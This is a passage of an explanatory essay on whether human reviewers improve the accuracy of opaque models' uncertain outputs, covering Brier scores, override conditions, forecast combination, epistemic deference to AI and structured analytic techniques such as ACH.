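# Whether human review improves the uncertain outputs of opaque models

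## The question and how accuracy is measured

Human review of model output means that a person checks what a statistical or AI model produces before anyone acts on it. Intelligence analysts, doctors, judges and professional forecasters all do this kind of work. For example, an analyst might receive a model's warning that there is a 70% chance of an armed clash on a disputed border within the next 30 days. She cannot see how the model reached that figure. She must pass the warning on, change it or reject it, and someone more senior will act on what she sends. Whether her review makes the final figure more accurate, over many such warnings, is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what she is compared with.

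The model in this case is opaque, meaning that its users see its output, and perhaps a stated confidence or an explanation, but cannot follow how it produced that output. The output is uncertain, in that it is either a probability or a plain answer that may be wrong. The analyst is the reviewer, who may accept, change or reject the output, and adjudication is choosing among those options case by case. Replacing the model's answer with her own is an override. Changes to numbers and probabilities are often partial, say from 70% to 55%, and are usually called adjustments. Her best reason for making an adjustment is private information, meaning relevant facts that she has and the model does not, such as what a colleague near the border told her on a call that morning.

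Review can serve purposes other than accuracy. Berger, Analytis and colleagues point out in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) that the law can hold a human expert accountable in a way that it cannot hold an algorithm. That might make a reviewer worth having even if she did not make the outputs more accurate.

### Three comparisons

Suppose an analyst working without the model gets 60 of 100 cases right, the model alone gets 80 right, and the analyst reviewing the model's outputs gets 72 right. Review gets 12 more cases right than the analyst alone, but 8 fewer than the model-alone baseline, which is the accuracy from accepting every output unchanged.

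Only the second figure helps show whether her review added anything. If the model is more accurate than she is, she would beat her own unaided record even by accepting every output without reading it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some experiments still measure only the gain over the person alone.

The choice of comparison can reverse the sign of a result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' g). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The same team's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which mostly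 covered older kinds of AI, found a gain of 0.64 on the first comparison and a loss of 0.23 on the second.

A person and a model show complementarity, which some papers call synergy, when together they do better than either does alone. This test matches the model-alone baseline only when the model is the stronger of the two. The pooled loss needs some care to interpret because results varied widely between experiments, many of the tasks were not review in the analyst's sense, and the few studies that tested the AI alone may differ from the rest.

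The remaining comparison is with a fixed average. If the analyst had written down 40% before she saw the model's 70%, a clerk could have averaged the two and sent up 55% without any adjudication. Such averages can be hard to beat because the errors of two sources partly cancel. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing random scatter. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, studied five business forecasting situations in which a combination of model and manager always did better than either alone. The combination raised R², the share of variation that a forecast accounts for, by an average of 0.09 over the better single source. They then assessed a simple rule that gave the model and the manager equal weight.

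However, an average is inadequate as the only benchmark. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a forecasting tournament about new ventures, combined the best human evaluator with the best language model and got a correlation of 0.67, lower than the model had achieved alone. Where one source is much stronger, mixing in the weaker one lowers accuracy, so a reviewer could beat the average and still do worse than the model alone. A sound study therefore compares the reviewer with both the average and the model alone, and it collects the person's own judgment before showing the model's.

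Yes-or-no answers can't be usefully averaged, but a fixed rule can combine them. Berger and colleagues had a person and an AI judge each case separately. If the two agreed, their answer stood. If they disagreed, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer broke the tie. Across 10 datasets, from skin lesions to deepfake videos, this rule was 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate than people who decided after seeing the AI's advice. The comparison is imperfect because the rule used a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and the researchers computed its results by pairing existing judgments. Still, it shows that people's knowledge can be useful even where they apply it poorly when reviewing a model's output.

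### The Brier score

A 70% warning is neither right nor wrong, so counting correct answers cannot measure its accuracy. The standard measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the clash happens, the 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If it does not, the forecast scores (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

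Two versions of the Brier score are in use, and the studies do not always report which one they follow. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), written for weather forecasters, adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. A 70% forecast of a clash is also a 30% forecast of no clash, so if the clash happens, the score is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. This original version runs from 0 to 2, and the simpler version runs from 0 to 1. For questions with two possible answers, the original score is always double the simpler one.

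Even studies of the same data can use different scales. The Good Judgment Project was a research team in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) scored the project's forecasters from 0 to 2, so a 75% forecast of an event that happens earns 0.125. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), a later analysis of the project's data, used a scale from 0 to 1, as does *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the technical report on an AI forecasting system. The difference is large enough to mislead. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) calculates that a forecaster who is 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.32, which is on the 0-to-2 scale. The same record scores 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale.

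*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, introduced a third scale, the Brier Index, for ForecastBench, a benchmark of AI forecasting. The index is 1 minus the square root of the 0-to-1 score, expressed as a percentage, so higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50%. It is not the percentage of questions answered correctly.

The Brier score is suitable for judging review because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. Suppose that clashes follow 70% of warnings like the analyst's. If she leaves the figure at 70%, her average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she raises it to 90% to sound decisive, her average is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. But the raised figure scores better whenever a clash occurs, 0.01 against 0.09, and that happens in seven cases out of ten. A handful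 of remembered successes is therefore weak evidence about a reviewer, because an adjustment that makes forecasts worse on average can look like good judgment most of the time.

### Calibration, discrimination, bias and noise

A Brier score combines several qualities that review can change separately. One is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the model issues 100 warnings at 70% and about 70 clashes follow, it is well calibrated at that level. Another is discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

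Brier's rain forecasts illustrate both. In a set of ten, it rained three times. A forecaster who could not tell one day from another could have said 30% every time, which is perfectly calibrated, and scored 0.42 on the original scale. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 because they separated most of the wet days from the dry ones. In a longer series of 85, rain followed 7% of the forecasts below 20% and half of the forecasts of 80% or more. The forecasters ranked the chances of rain correctly but gave probabilities that were too high. A table that converts "80% or more" into "50%" would correct that sort of error in every case at once, without a reviewer.

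Bias is error in the same direction across cases. An analyst who takes ten percentage points off every warning because she dislikes raising alarms adds bias to a well-calibrated model's forecasts. Noise is unwanted variation in judgments that should agree. If two analysts with the same facts change the same 70% warning to 50% and 85%, at least part of the difference is noise, which can reduce accuracy even when their average is about right.

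Satopää and colleagues use two tosses of a fair coin to separate these errors from useful information. The forecaster gives the probability that both tosses land heads. The scores below come from the formula and use the scale from 0 to 1.

| The forecaster's situation | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the odds, sees neither toss | 25% every time | 0.188 |
| Sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
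| Sees neither toss, thinks heads comes up 60% of the time | 36% every time | 0.200 |
| Takes an unrelated toss for the first one | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

The forecaster who sees the first toss and the one who sees an unrelated toss make the same forecasts with the same frequency, and both average 25%, which is correct. We have to compare the forecasts with the outcomes to tell that the first forecaster has gained information and the second has added noise. Similarly, a reviewer's large and frequent adjustments may reflect real knowledge of the cases or a response to irrelevant details.

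### Which changes count as adjudication

A reviewer can make two opposite errors. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when available evidence shows that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is giving a machine's output less weight than its record deserves, often after seeing it err. Experiments have found both, and they can occur in the same person. For example, an analyst might pass on a 70% warning of a clash on Monday although she has a report that the troops have gone home. No clash follows, and on Thursday, still annoyed, she cuts a well-founded 70% to 30%.

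Many papers use the more neutral terms over-reliance, for accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, for rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews how researchers measure them. A reviewer's acceptance rate isn't enough to measure either one. If a model is right 75 times in 100 and she accepts 75 of its answers, she may have accepted all 25 wrong answers and rejected 25 right ones. To detect these errors, experiments such as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) record the person's answer before and after the advice, and note which was correct. A person over-relies by dropping a right answer for wrong advice, and under-relies by keeping a wrong answer despite right advice.

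For review to count as meaningful adjudication, the reviewer's changes must improve outcomes by more than luck would explain. Suppose she rejects 10 of the model's 70% warnings and passes each one on as 30%. If the model is well calibrated, about 3 of any 10 such warnings will be false alarms, so finding 3 among her rejections shows no skill. Her changes would then have worsened the average Brier score on those cases from 0.21 to 0.37. If 8 of the 10 were false alarms, her changes would have improved the score from 0.41 to 0.17. If she picked warnings at random, she would find at least 8 false alarms less than once in 600 attempts.

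To improve accuracy, reviewers must identify wrong outputs better than chance, but that alone is not enough. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials and participants overrode it in 30.5%. Participants had some sense of where the advice was wrong, overriding about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. But correct advice was three times as common, so overrides of correct advice made up 20.8% of all trials and overrides of wrong advice only 9.7%. The final decisions were therefore right in at most 64% of trials, compared with 75% if participants had accepted all the advice.

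*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applied a test of this kind to real decisions by bail judges in a large American city, who saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. A judge who detains more people will see less misconduct before trial merely because fewer defendants are free to commit it. The study therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that the comparison measured only skill in choosing whom to release. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random ones, while 10% outperformed the algorithm.

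The comparison was difficult because nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers had to estimate this, which they could do because cases reached strict and lenient judges more or less at random. Most workplaces that use reviewers have no such natural experiment.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) presents a statistical test of whether an expert's forecasts contain information that no algorithm could reproduce from the data it has. Its test case involves emergency physicians and a risk score for patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The paper argues that experts may have something to add even when the algorithm easily outperforms them. Even if the test gives a positive result, whether the physicians' knowledge affects the final decision depends on how the hospital combines their judgment with the risk score.

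## When a reviewer can improve a model's output, in theory

### The override condition

Two rates determine whether review makes yes-or-no outputs more accurate. Let a be the share of the model's wrong answers that the reviewer reverses, and b the share of its right answers that she reverses. With only two possible answers, reversing a wrong one always corrects it and reversing a right one always spoils it. If the model is right with probability p, then over N outputs she corrects N(1 − p)a answers and spoils Npb. Review therefore beats the model-alone baseline only when

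a/b > p/(1 − p)

Review improves a model's accuracy when the reviewer's chance of reversing a wrong answer, divided by the chance of reversing a right one, exceeds the model's odds of being right. A model with 90% accuracy gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one.

If a reviewer reverses half of the model's wrong answers (a = 0.5) and one in twenty of its right ones (b = 0.05), the ratio a/b is 10. The results for 1,000 outputs then depend on the model's accuracy.

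| Model accuracy | Odds of being right | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 100 | 40 | +60 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 45 | +5 |
| 95% | 19 | 25 | 47.5 | −22.5 |
| 99% | 99 | 5 | 49.5 | −44.5 |

Her skill is the same in every row. She breaks even when the model's accuracy is a/(a + b), or about 91%, and she lowers accuracy with any better model. She raises accuracy only if more than half of her overrides fall on wrong answers. With the 90% model, 50 of her 95 overrides do, but with the 95% model, only 25 of about 72 do.

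*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff screening calls to a child maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. They therefore overrode wrong scores at a higher rate (a) than correct ones (b), which is necessary for a gain but not sufficient. In the earlier experiment, where the AI was right in 75% of trials, the ratio of a to b was only 1.4. Overrides at those rates would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

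The two rates can change as models improve. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are costly, notes that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets. A better model makes fewer errors, so a may fall as the condition gets stricter. The paper also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy.

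But a reviewer can become more selective. Suppose she overrides the 95% model only on her strongest evidence, reversing 20% of its wrong answers and 0.5% of its right ones. She now corrects 10 answers and spoils about 5, for a net gain of about 5, whereas her old habits would have produced a net loss of 22.5. A reviewer should therefore override a better model less often and on stronger evidence. The maximum benefit of review also shrinks, since only 50 errors remain to correct.

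The condition is harder to meet when there are more than two possible answers. A doctor may correctly reject a model's diagnosis but replace it with another wrong one, so *a* should count only the overrides that end in the correct answer.

### Reviewing only some outputs

The condition applies to any group of outputs, not just the whole set, which is the argument for selective review, where only some outputs go to a person. Suppose the model with 90% accuracy also gives a confidence score for each output, and the 200 outputs with the lowest scores are only 65% accurate, so 70 are wrong and 130 are right. On average, the same reviewer (a = 0.5, b = 0.05) corrects 35 of the wrong answers and spoils 6.5 of the right ones, a net gain of 28.5 correct answers.

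The other 800 outputs contain 30 wrong answers and 770 right ones. If she reviews those too, she corrects 15 and spoils 38.5, a net loss of 23.5. Reviewing everything therefore gives the net gain of 5 in the table, compared with 28.5 from reviewing a fifth of the outputs.

This calculation assumes that she is as good on the model's hard cases as on its easy ones. She may well be worse, because blurred scans and thin reporting are hard for people too. But she could be considerably worse without lowering accuracy. At 65% accuracy, the model gives only about 1.9 right answers for every wrong one, so if she reversed 30% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones, she would still correct slightly more answers than she spoiled.

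A more serious weakness is that selective review depends on the model's confidence to identify likely errors. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the 200 outputs would be 90% accurate like the rest, and reviewing them would increase the number of correct answers by one. Even when confidence does help predict accuracy, selective review leaves the 30 confident errors uncorrected.

Formal work on selective review often leaves out the reviewer's errors. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) openly assumes, as a simplification, that reviewers are always right so that it can study how thresholds and review budgets interact. A perfect reviewer would correct 70 of the 200 uncertain answers and another 30 among the rest, so the only reason to stop at 200 would be to save her time. If she can make mistakes, another reason to stop is that sending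 her more outputs can make the results worse.

### Errors that cost different amounts

So far every error has counted the same, but an office that watches a border would probably rather have a false alarm than miss a clash. Suppose a missed clash is five times as bad as a false alarm. The override condition then multiplies the model's odds by the severity of the error that a mistaken override creates, and divides them by the severity of the error that a correct override removes.

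Suppose a missed clash counts as much as five false alarms, and 95% of the model's 1,000 "no clash" answers are right. A mistaken override of one of these answers creates a false alarm and a correct one prevents a missed clash, so the threshold falls from 19 to 19/5, or 3.8. The reviewer with a ratio of 10 exceeds this threshold. She prevents 25 missed clashes, equivalent to 125 false alarms, and creates 47.5 false alarms. For 1,000 "clash" answers with the same accuracy, the threshold rises to 19 × 5, or 95. She now prevents 25 false alarms but causes 47.5 missed clashes, equivalent to 237.5 false alarms. At least on this record, the office should let her change "no clash" to "clash" but not the reverse.

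*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) derives a similar rule for the reverse arrangement, in which an algorithm reviews a person's decisions. The algorithm recommends the opposite decision only where the person errs often enough that reversing the decision would improve results, and the rule weights each type of error separately.

Some of this gain doesn't require a reviewer. If the model reports calibrated probabilities, the office can issue a warning whenever the chance of a clash is above one in six, because beyond that point the expected loss from staying silent exceeds that from a false alarm. A study that compares a reviewer who weighs these losses with a model that uses a 50% cut-off would overstate her contribution, since changing the cut-off could achieve some of the same gain. A fair comparison would use a model whose cut-off already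 reflects the losses.

### Combining two estimates

When the output is a number or a probability, the reviewer can compromise between the model's estimate and her own. If she estimates 40% and the model gives 70%, any figure in between is a weighted average of the two, and choosing one means deciding how much weight her own estimate should get.

Statisticians have a standard answer, which *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, traces to Bates and Granger in 1969. Assume that both estimates are unbiased, so that neither is too high or too low on average. Let s_m and s_h be the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the model's and the human's errors, and let r be the correlation between those errors. If the human estimate gets weight w and the model's gets 1 − w, the expected squared error of the combination is

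(1 − w)² s_m² + w² s_h² + 2w(1 − w) r s_m s_h

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest squared error:

w = (s_m² − r s_m s_h) / (s_m² + s_h² − 2 r s_m s_h)

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) generalizes this two-forecast formula to any number of forecasts, using all the error variances and covariances.

Suppose the model's typical error is 1, the reviewer's is 1.5, and the correlation between their errors is 0.3. The best weight on the reviewer's estimate is then 0.55/2.35, or 0.23, which cuts the expected squared error from 1, for the model alone, to 0.87. So a reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still improve its output. However, equal weights raise the expected squared error to 1.04. Because the error curve is symmetric around its lowest point, any reviewer weight above twice the best one, here 0.47, gives a larger expected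 squared error than using the model alone.

If the border analyst and her model had errors in these proportions, she should move the model's 70% to 63%. Moving it below about 56% would make the estimate worse on average than the model's alone, so the halfway figure of 55% is slightly too low. Simple averaging worked well for Blattberg and Hoch's managers, but it is only safe when the person and the model are fairly close in accuracy. At a correlation of 0.3, averaging beats the model alone only if the person's typical error is less than about 1.46 times the model's.

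The correlation r between the reviewer's errors and the model's matters as much as her accuracy. The best human weight is above zero only if r is smaller than s_m/s_h, which is 0.67 in this example. A reviewer with a higher r adds nothing, even if her estimates are informative by themselves. If her typical error were three times the model's, with r still at 0.3, her best weight would be about 0.01 and the gain about a tenth of one percent. In forecasts of events, chance raises the correlation because neither the reviewer nor the model can foresee it, and it adds the same amount to both their errors.

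Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested the same idea on choices between two answers. The 171 neuroscience experts and three Llama 2 language models had to pick the real abstract of a study over a version with altered results. A regression combined their judgments, weighting each by its confidence. The models were more accurate than the experts, yet adding an expert's judgment improved all seven possible teams of models. The researchers attribute the improvement to two conditions: experts and models were both more often right when they were more confident, and they found different items difficult.

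The experts never saw the models' answers, so the result shows that they had useful information, but not that they would have used it well as reviewers. Yáñez and colleagues also chose models that were only modestly better than the experts, because the gain can disappear when one partner is far better than the other. A human could add nothing to a model that never made a mistake.

If the reviewer's estimates are biased, so that her errors average B rather than zero, the combination's squared error rises by (wB)². With B = 1 in the example, the squared error at the old best weight of 0.23 rises from 0.87 to 0.93, and equal weights give 1.29. The best weight falls to 0.16, and any weight above 0.33 makes the combination worse than the model alone. Averaging estimates from many reviewers reduces noise but does not remove a bias they share.

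A steady bias that someone has measured can be subtracted before the estimates are combined. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a version by Granger and Ramanathan that adds a constant term and lets the weights sum to something other than one, which has much the same effect. A bias that varies with the analyst's mood is harder to remove.

The formula also needs values for s_m, s_h and r, which must come from past cases in which the person committed to an estimate before seeing the model's. With few such cases, the values are rough and can produce weights that do worse than a plain average. The weights also depend on squared error being the right measure. *Forecast combinations* reports that the best weights can change a great deal when errors in one direction are more harmful than errors in the other.

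### The broken leg

Neither calculation explains where a reviewer's useful information comes from. According to *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022), adjustments can improve accuracy when the algorithm is deficient or when the person knows something important that it does not.

The classic example of a reviewer having relevant information that the model lacks comes from psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared clinicians' judgment with simple formulas. Suppose a formula correctly gives a 90% chance that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer learns that he has just broken his leg. The observer should override the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data.

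When Meehl wrote, some psychologists doubted that statistics applied to individuals at all. Gordon Allport, for example, had objected that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. Meehl's broken-leg example shows that this objection is partly right, because a group's rate is a good forecast for one of its members only until someone learns a fact that sets that member apart.

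A 90% chance of a cinema trip means odds of nine to one, so a fact about the man brings the chance below 50% only if it is more than nine times as common on nights when he stays at home as on nights when he goes out. A broken leg easily meets this requirement, but a tired look that is twice as common on nights at home only lowers the chance to 82%. This requirement is the same as the override condition, because a/b measures how much more common the reviewer's grounds for an override are among the model's wrong answers than among its right ones.

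Meehl thought the argument gave clinicians little freedom. In a 1989 review in *Science*, he and the psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians left to themselves find too many exceptions, so their mistaken changes outnumber their correct ones. Almost every patient or border has something unusual about it, and it is easy to mistake an unusual fact for a decisive one.

A reviewer who spots every real broken leg can still do more harm than good if she also acts on many false ones. Suppose that in 10 of 1,000 cases a decisive fact shows that a 90% accurate model is wrong, and the reviewer catches all 10. She also overrides 22 other outputs because of facts that turn out to be irrelevant. The model is right ten times in eleven among the other 990 outputs, so she spoils 20 answers and corrects 2 by luck. In total, she corrects 12 answers and spoils 20. The two numbers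 would have been about equal if she had made 12 mistaken overrides instead of 22.

Opacity makes the test harder to apply, because the reviewer may not know whether the model's output already reflects her fact. Suppose the analyst hears from her colleague that the troops have gone home, and cuts the 70% to 40%. If the model used satellite images that show the same withdrawal, the 70% already accounts for it, and she has counted the fact twice. According to the philosopher Adam Elga, the ideal response to extra evidence is to adopt the view that the better-placed source would have held if it had the evidence too. An analyst who cannot see what went into the 70% has to guess what that view would be.

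A reviewer who knows a fact the model lacks can sometimes give it to the model and take the new figure instead of guessing. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* describes an intermediate approach, suggested in work on predicting the length of surgery. People estimate how far their private information should move the prediction, and the algorithm uses that adjustment as an input in place of their own forecast. It can then learn from past cases how much weight to give the adjustments.

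### Deferring to an authority

Philosophers have long disputed what a person should do with her own reasons once a more reliable source has given its answer. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that the orders of a legitimate authority are "pre-emptive" reasons, which replace a person's own reasons for acting instead of being weighed alongside them. *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014) explains how Linda Zagzebski extended this idea to belief. In her account, an authority's belief replaces my other reasons bearing on the matter. I am justified in treating it that way if I judge, after careful reflection, that I will do better by believing what the authority believes than by working out the answer myself. Raz also accepted that expert advice could work like this, and held that people who don't let it pre-empt their own assessment lose its benefit.

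The main argument for pre-emption rests on the authority's track record. If the analyst gets 60 of 100 cases right, the model gets 80, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in about 44 cases. The model is right in 32 of these and she is right in 12. Suppose she keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements, with no skill in choosing which. Compared with always accepting the model's answer, she loses 16 right answers and gains 6, for a total of 70. She reaches 80 only by deferring every time, so a compromise policy of leaning toward the authority leaves her less accurate than the authority.

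The argument depends on the analyst having no skill in choosing when to overrule the model. Opponents such as Jennifer Lackey hold that a person should weigh expert testimony as evidence alongside everything else she knows. Lackey has suggested deferring unless one is certain that the authority is wrong. If the analyst overruled the model only in the 6 disagreements where she was certain, and was right in 5 of them, she would score 84.

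Defenders of pre-emption can answer that anyone who can pick out those 6 cases so reliably is better placed on them than the model, which is therefore not an authority on them. The disagreement is then partly about how narrowly to define the domain in which a model is an authority. A model's record is usually an average over a whole domain. An average of 80% is compatible with the reviewer knowing better in some kinds of cases, but the track record argument doesn't help her find them.

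Lackey also objects that someone who has set aside all her own reasons may have nothing left with which to recognize an outrageous instruction. The stock example is a trusted doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. Zagzebski replies that the patient can withdraw her trust, because she is more certain that the dose is wrong than that the doctor is a reliable guide. This seems right, but it means the patient still relies on her own judgment of the advice, at least in extreme cases. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey supports her objection with the case of experts who prey on the people who trust them. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Christoph Jäger objects to replacing all of one's previous reasons, since people want to understand a matter as well as to be right about it. That may be a good reason to keep thinking, but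 it isn't evidence that the final answer will be more accurate.

Whether a model can be an authority at all is also debatable. McMyler argues that, on Raz's own definition, authority is a power that someone exercises through acts such as ordering or telling. A gardener who copies a skilled neighbor's techniques gets better tomatoes without obeying the neighbor. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further and argues that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. These objections matter little for the analyst's purposes, because the track record argument requires only a source that is right more often than she is.

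### When the authority is opaque

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies the dispute to AI systems and argues that opacity strengthens the case against pre-emption. A human expert who is out of her depth may hesitate or contradict herself, and a colleague can at least partly reconstruct her reasoning, but many AI systems give no such signs. Users who know that a system has an excellent record may also assume that it has already considered their own reasons.

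Lange's alternative is to defer by default and to withhold or revisit deference under four conditions:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Under both this view and pre-emption, the reviewer should accept the output in an ordinary case. The views differ over the exceptions, and Lange does not say how strong each exception must be, but the override condition can settle that. Disagreement between two comparable sources is potentially a very good signal of which cases to review. If two models are each 90% accurate and err independently, they disagree on 180 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the first model is right in only half of those. The reviewer from the earlier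 examples would get about 40 more answers right by reviewing those cases alone. However, models with similar training data tend to share errors, which makes disagreements rarer and leaves more errors in the cases that are not reviewed.

The fourth condition, Meehl's broken leg, is the hardest to check when the model is opaque. If the reviewer can't see what information the system used, she can usually find something it "plausibly did not consider" whenever she wants an exception. Lange also argues for keeping her involved because experts who always defer may lose the skill to notice when a system fails. This would lower *a* in the override condition over time. That could justify some practice on cases where her answer does not count, but it doesn't show that her overrides improve accuracy today.

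The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the elements of it that matter for justifying the result. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible to know them all. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) interpret this to mean that the process has too many steps for a human to access and check. They wrote about computer simulations, where the worry is that opacity would leave nobody justified in believing the results.

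Durán and Formanek propose computational reliabilism, the view that a belief based on a simulation is justified if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more probable that the next cup will be good, and the drinker needn't know how the machine works. In their view, researchers must also have reasons to think the process is reliable. These can come from four sources: formal checks and comparison with data, agreement among differently built models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They regard expert knowledge alone as rather weak support. Durán's later chapter *Beyond Transparency* extends the approach from simulations to algorithms in general.

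On this account, a reviewer can be justified in accepting an output that she can't follow, and she has no reason to change the 70% just because she can't explain it. But she can usefully check whether the evidence for the model's reliability covers the case she is reviewing.

Humphreys has argued that a rare but egregious error can destroy a system's claim to reliability without noticeably changing its success rate. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that such errors, when they are not random, indicate that the evidence of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch because it reused guidance software that had a good record on Ariane 4, and the new rocket's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the software to store. Likewise, a face recognition system that performs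 well on passport photographs may fail when people start to wear surgical masks. A reviewer can notice either change without seeing inside the system.

Another of Durán's cases is closer to a broken-leg case, in which the reviewer knows a decisive fact that the model lacks. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman whose pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. A doctor who knew about the pets would have had good reason to override the score. The useful response for the system's owners is to correct the records of every pet owner, since other patients' doctors may not know about their pets.

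Weighting errors by their severity can partly answer Humphreys's objection, but a short record may contain no examples of rare, disastrous errors. A model with no catastrophic errors in 300 cases could still make one in every 100 on average, since a model with that error rate would produce a clean record of this length about 5% of the time. A reviewer whose job is to catch such errors is also hard to evaluate, because she will have few chances to show that she can.

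Like the analyst, the official who receives her final figure can't see how the model produced its 70%. He usually can't see how she changed it to 55% either. She may offer reasons, but it is easy to find reasons even for a change that makes the forecast worse. If a track record is what justifies relying on an opaque model, he needs one for her adjustments too, with the model's original figure recorded beside each adjustment.

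## Experiments on structured analytic techniques

Intelligence services already prescribe structured analytic techniques (SATs) for weighing uncertain evidence. These are fixed written procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. If the border analyst's superiors asked her to justify changing the model's 70% to 55%, she would probably use one. Trials of SATs can therefore help show whether reviewers judge better by following a procedure than by relying on their own approach.

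Structured analytic techniques (SATs) began as optional aids. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US legislation made them mandatory, and the United Kingdom adopted similar reforms. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), agencies adopted most SATs because the techniques looked sensible, with little testing.

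Richards Heuer of the CIA devised Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), one of the best-known structured analytic techniques. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". A 2009 US government handbook also called it highly effective for large amounts of data, but cited no evidence.

### How ACH works

ACH has eight steps:

1. List all the hypotheses. They should exclude one another and, if possible, cover every possibility.
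2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Rate how well each item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero is the most likely.
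6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items meant something different.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future developments that would support or undermine them.

In the fifth step, unusually, the analyst discards every positive rating. A hypothesis with four ratings of 2 and one of −2 therefore loses to a hypothesis with little in its favor and a single −1. Heuer wanted to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. His rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. Mandel and colleagues object that Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. A single item of evidence could rarely refute the claim that a particular country is building a nuclear weapon.

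The problem Mandel and colleagues gave their participants shows how ACH can depart from probability theory. In it, a government has captured a randomly chosen inhabitant of a fictional region with four tribes, and the analyst must judge which tribe he belongs to. She knows each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 features are in each tribe.

The table gives the percentage of each tribe that matches the captive. Rows with two features count twice because both features have the same percentages. The ACH ratings in parentheses follow one plausible rule: −2 for a match of 10% or less, −1 for a match above 10% and up to 25%, and no negative rating above 25%.

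| Evidence about the captive | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40; not religious | 10% (−2) | 10% (−2) | 90% | 90% |
| Uses social media; not from a large family | 75% | 50% | 25% (−1) | 50% |
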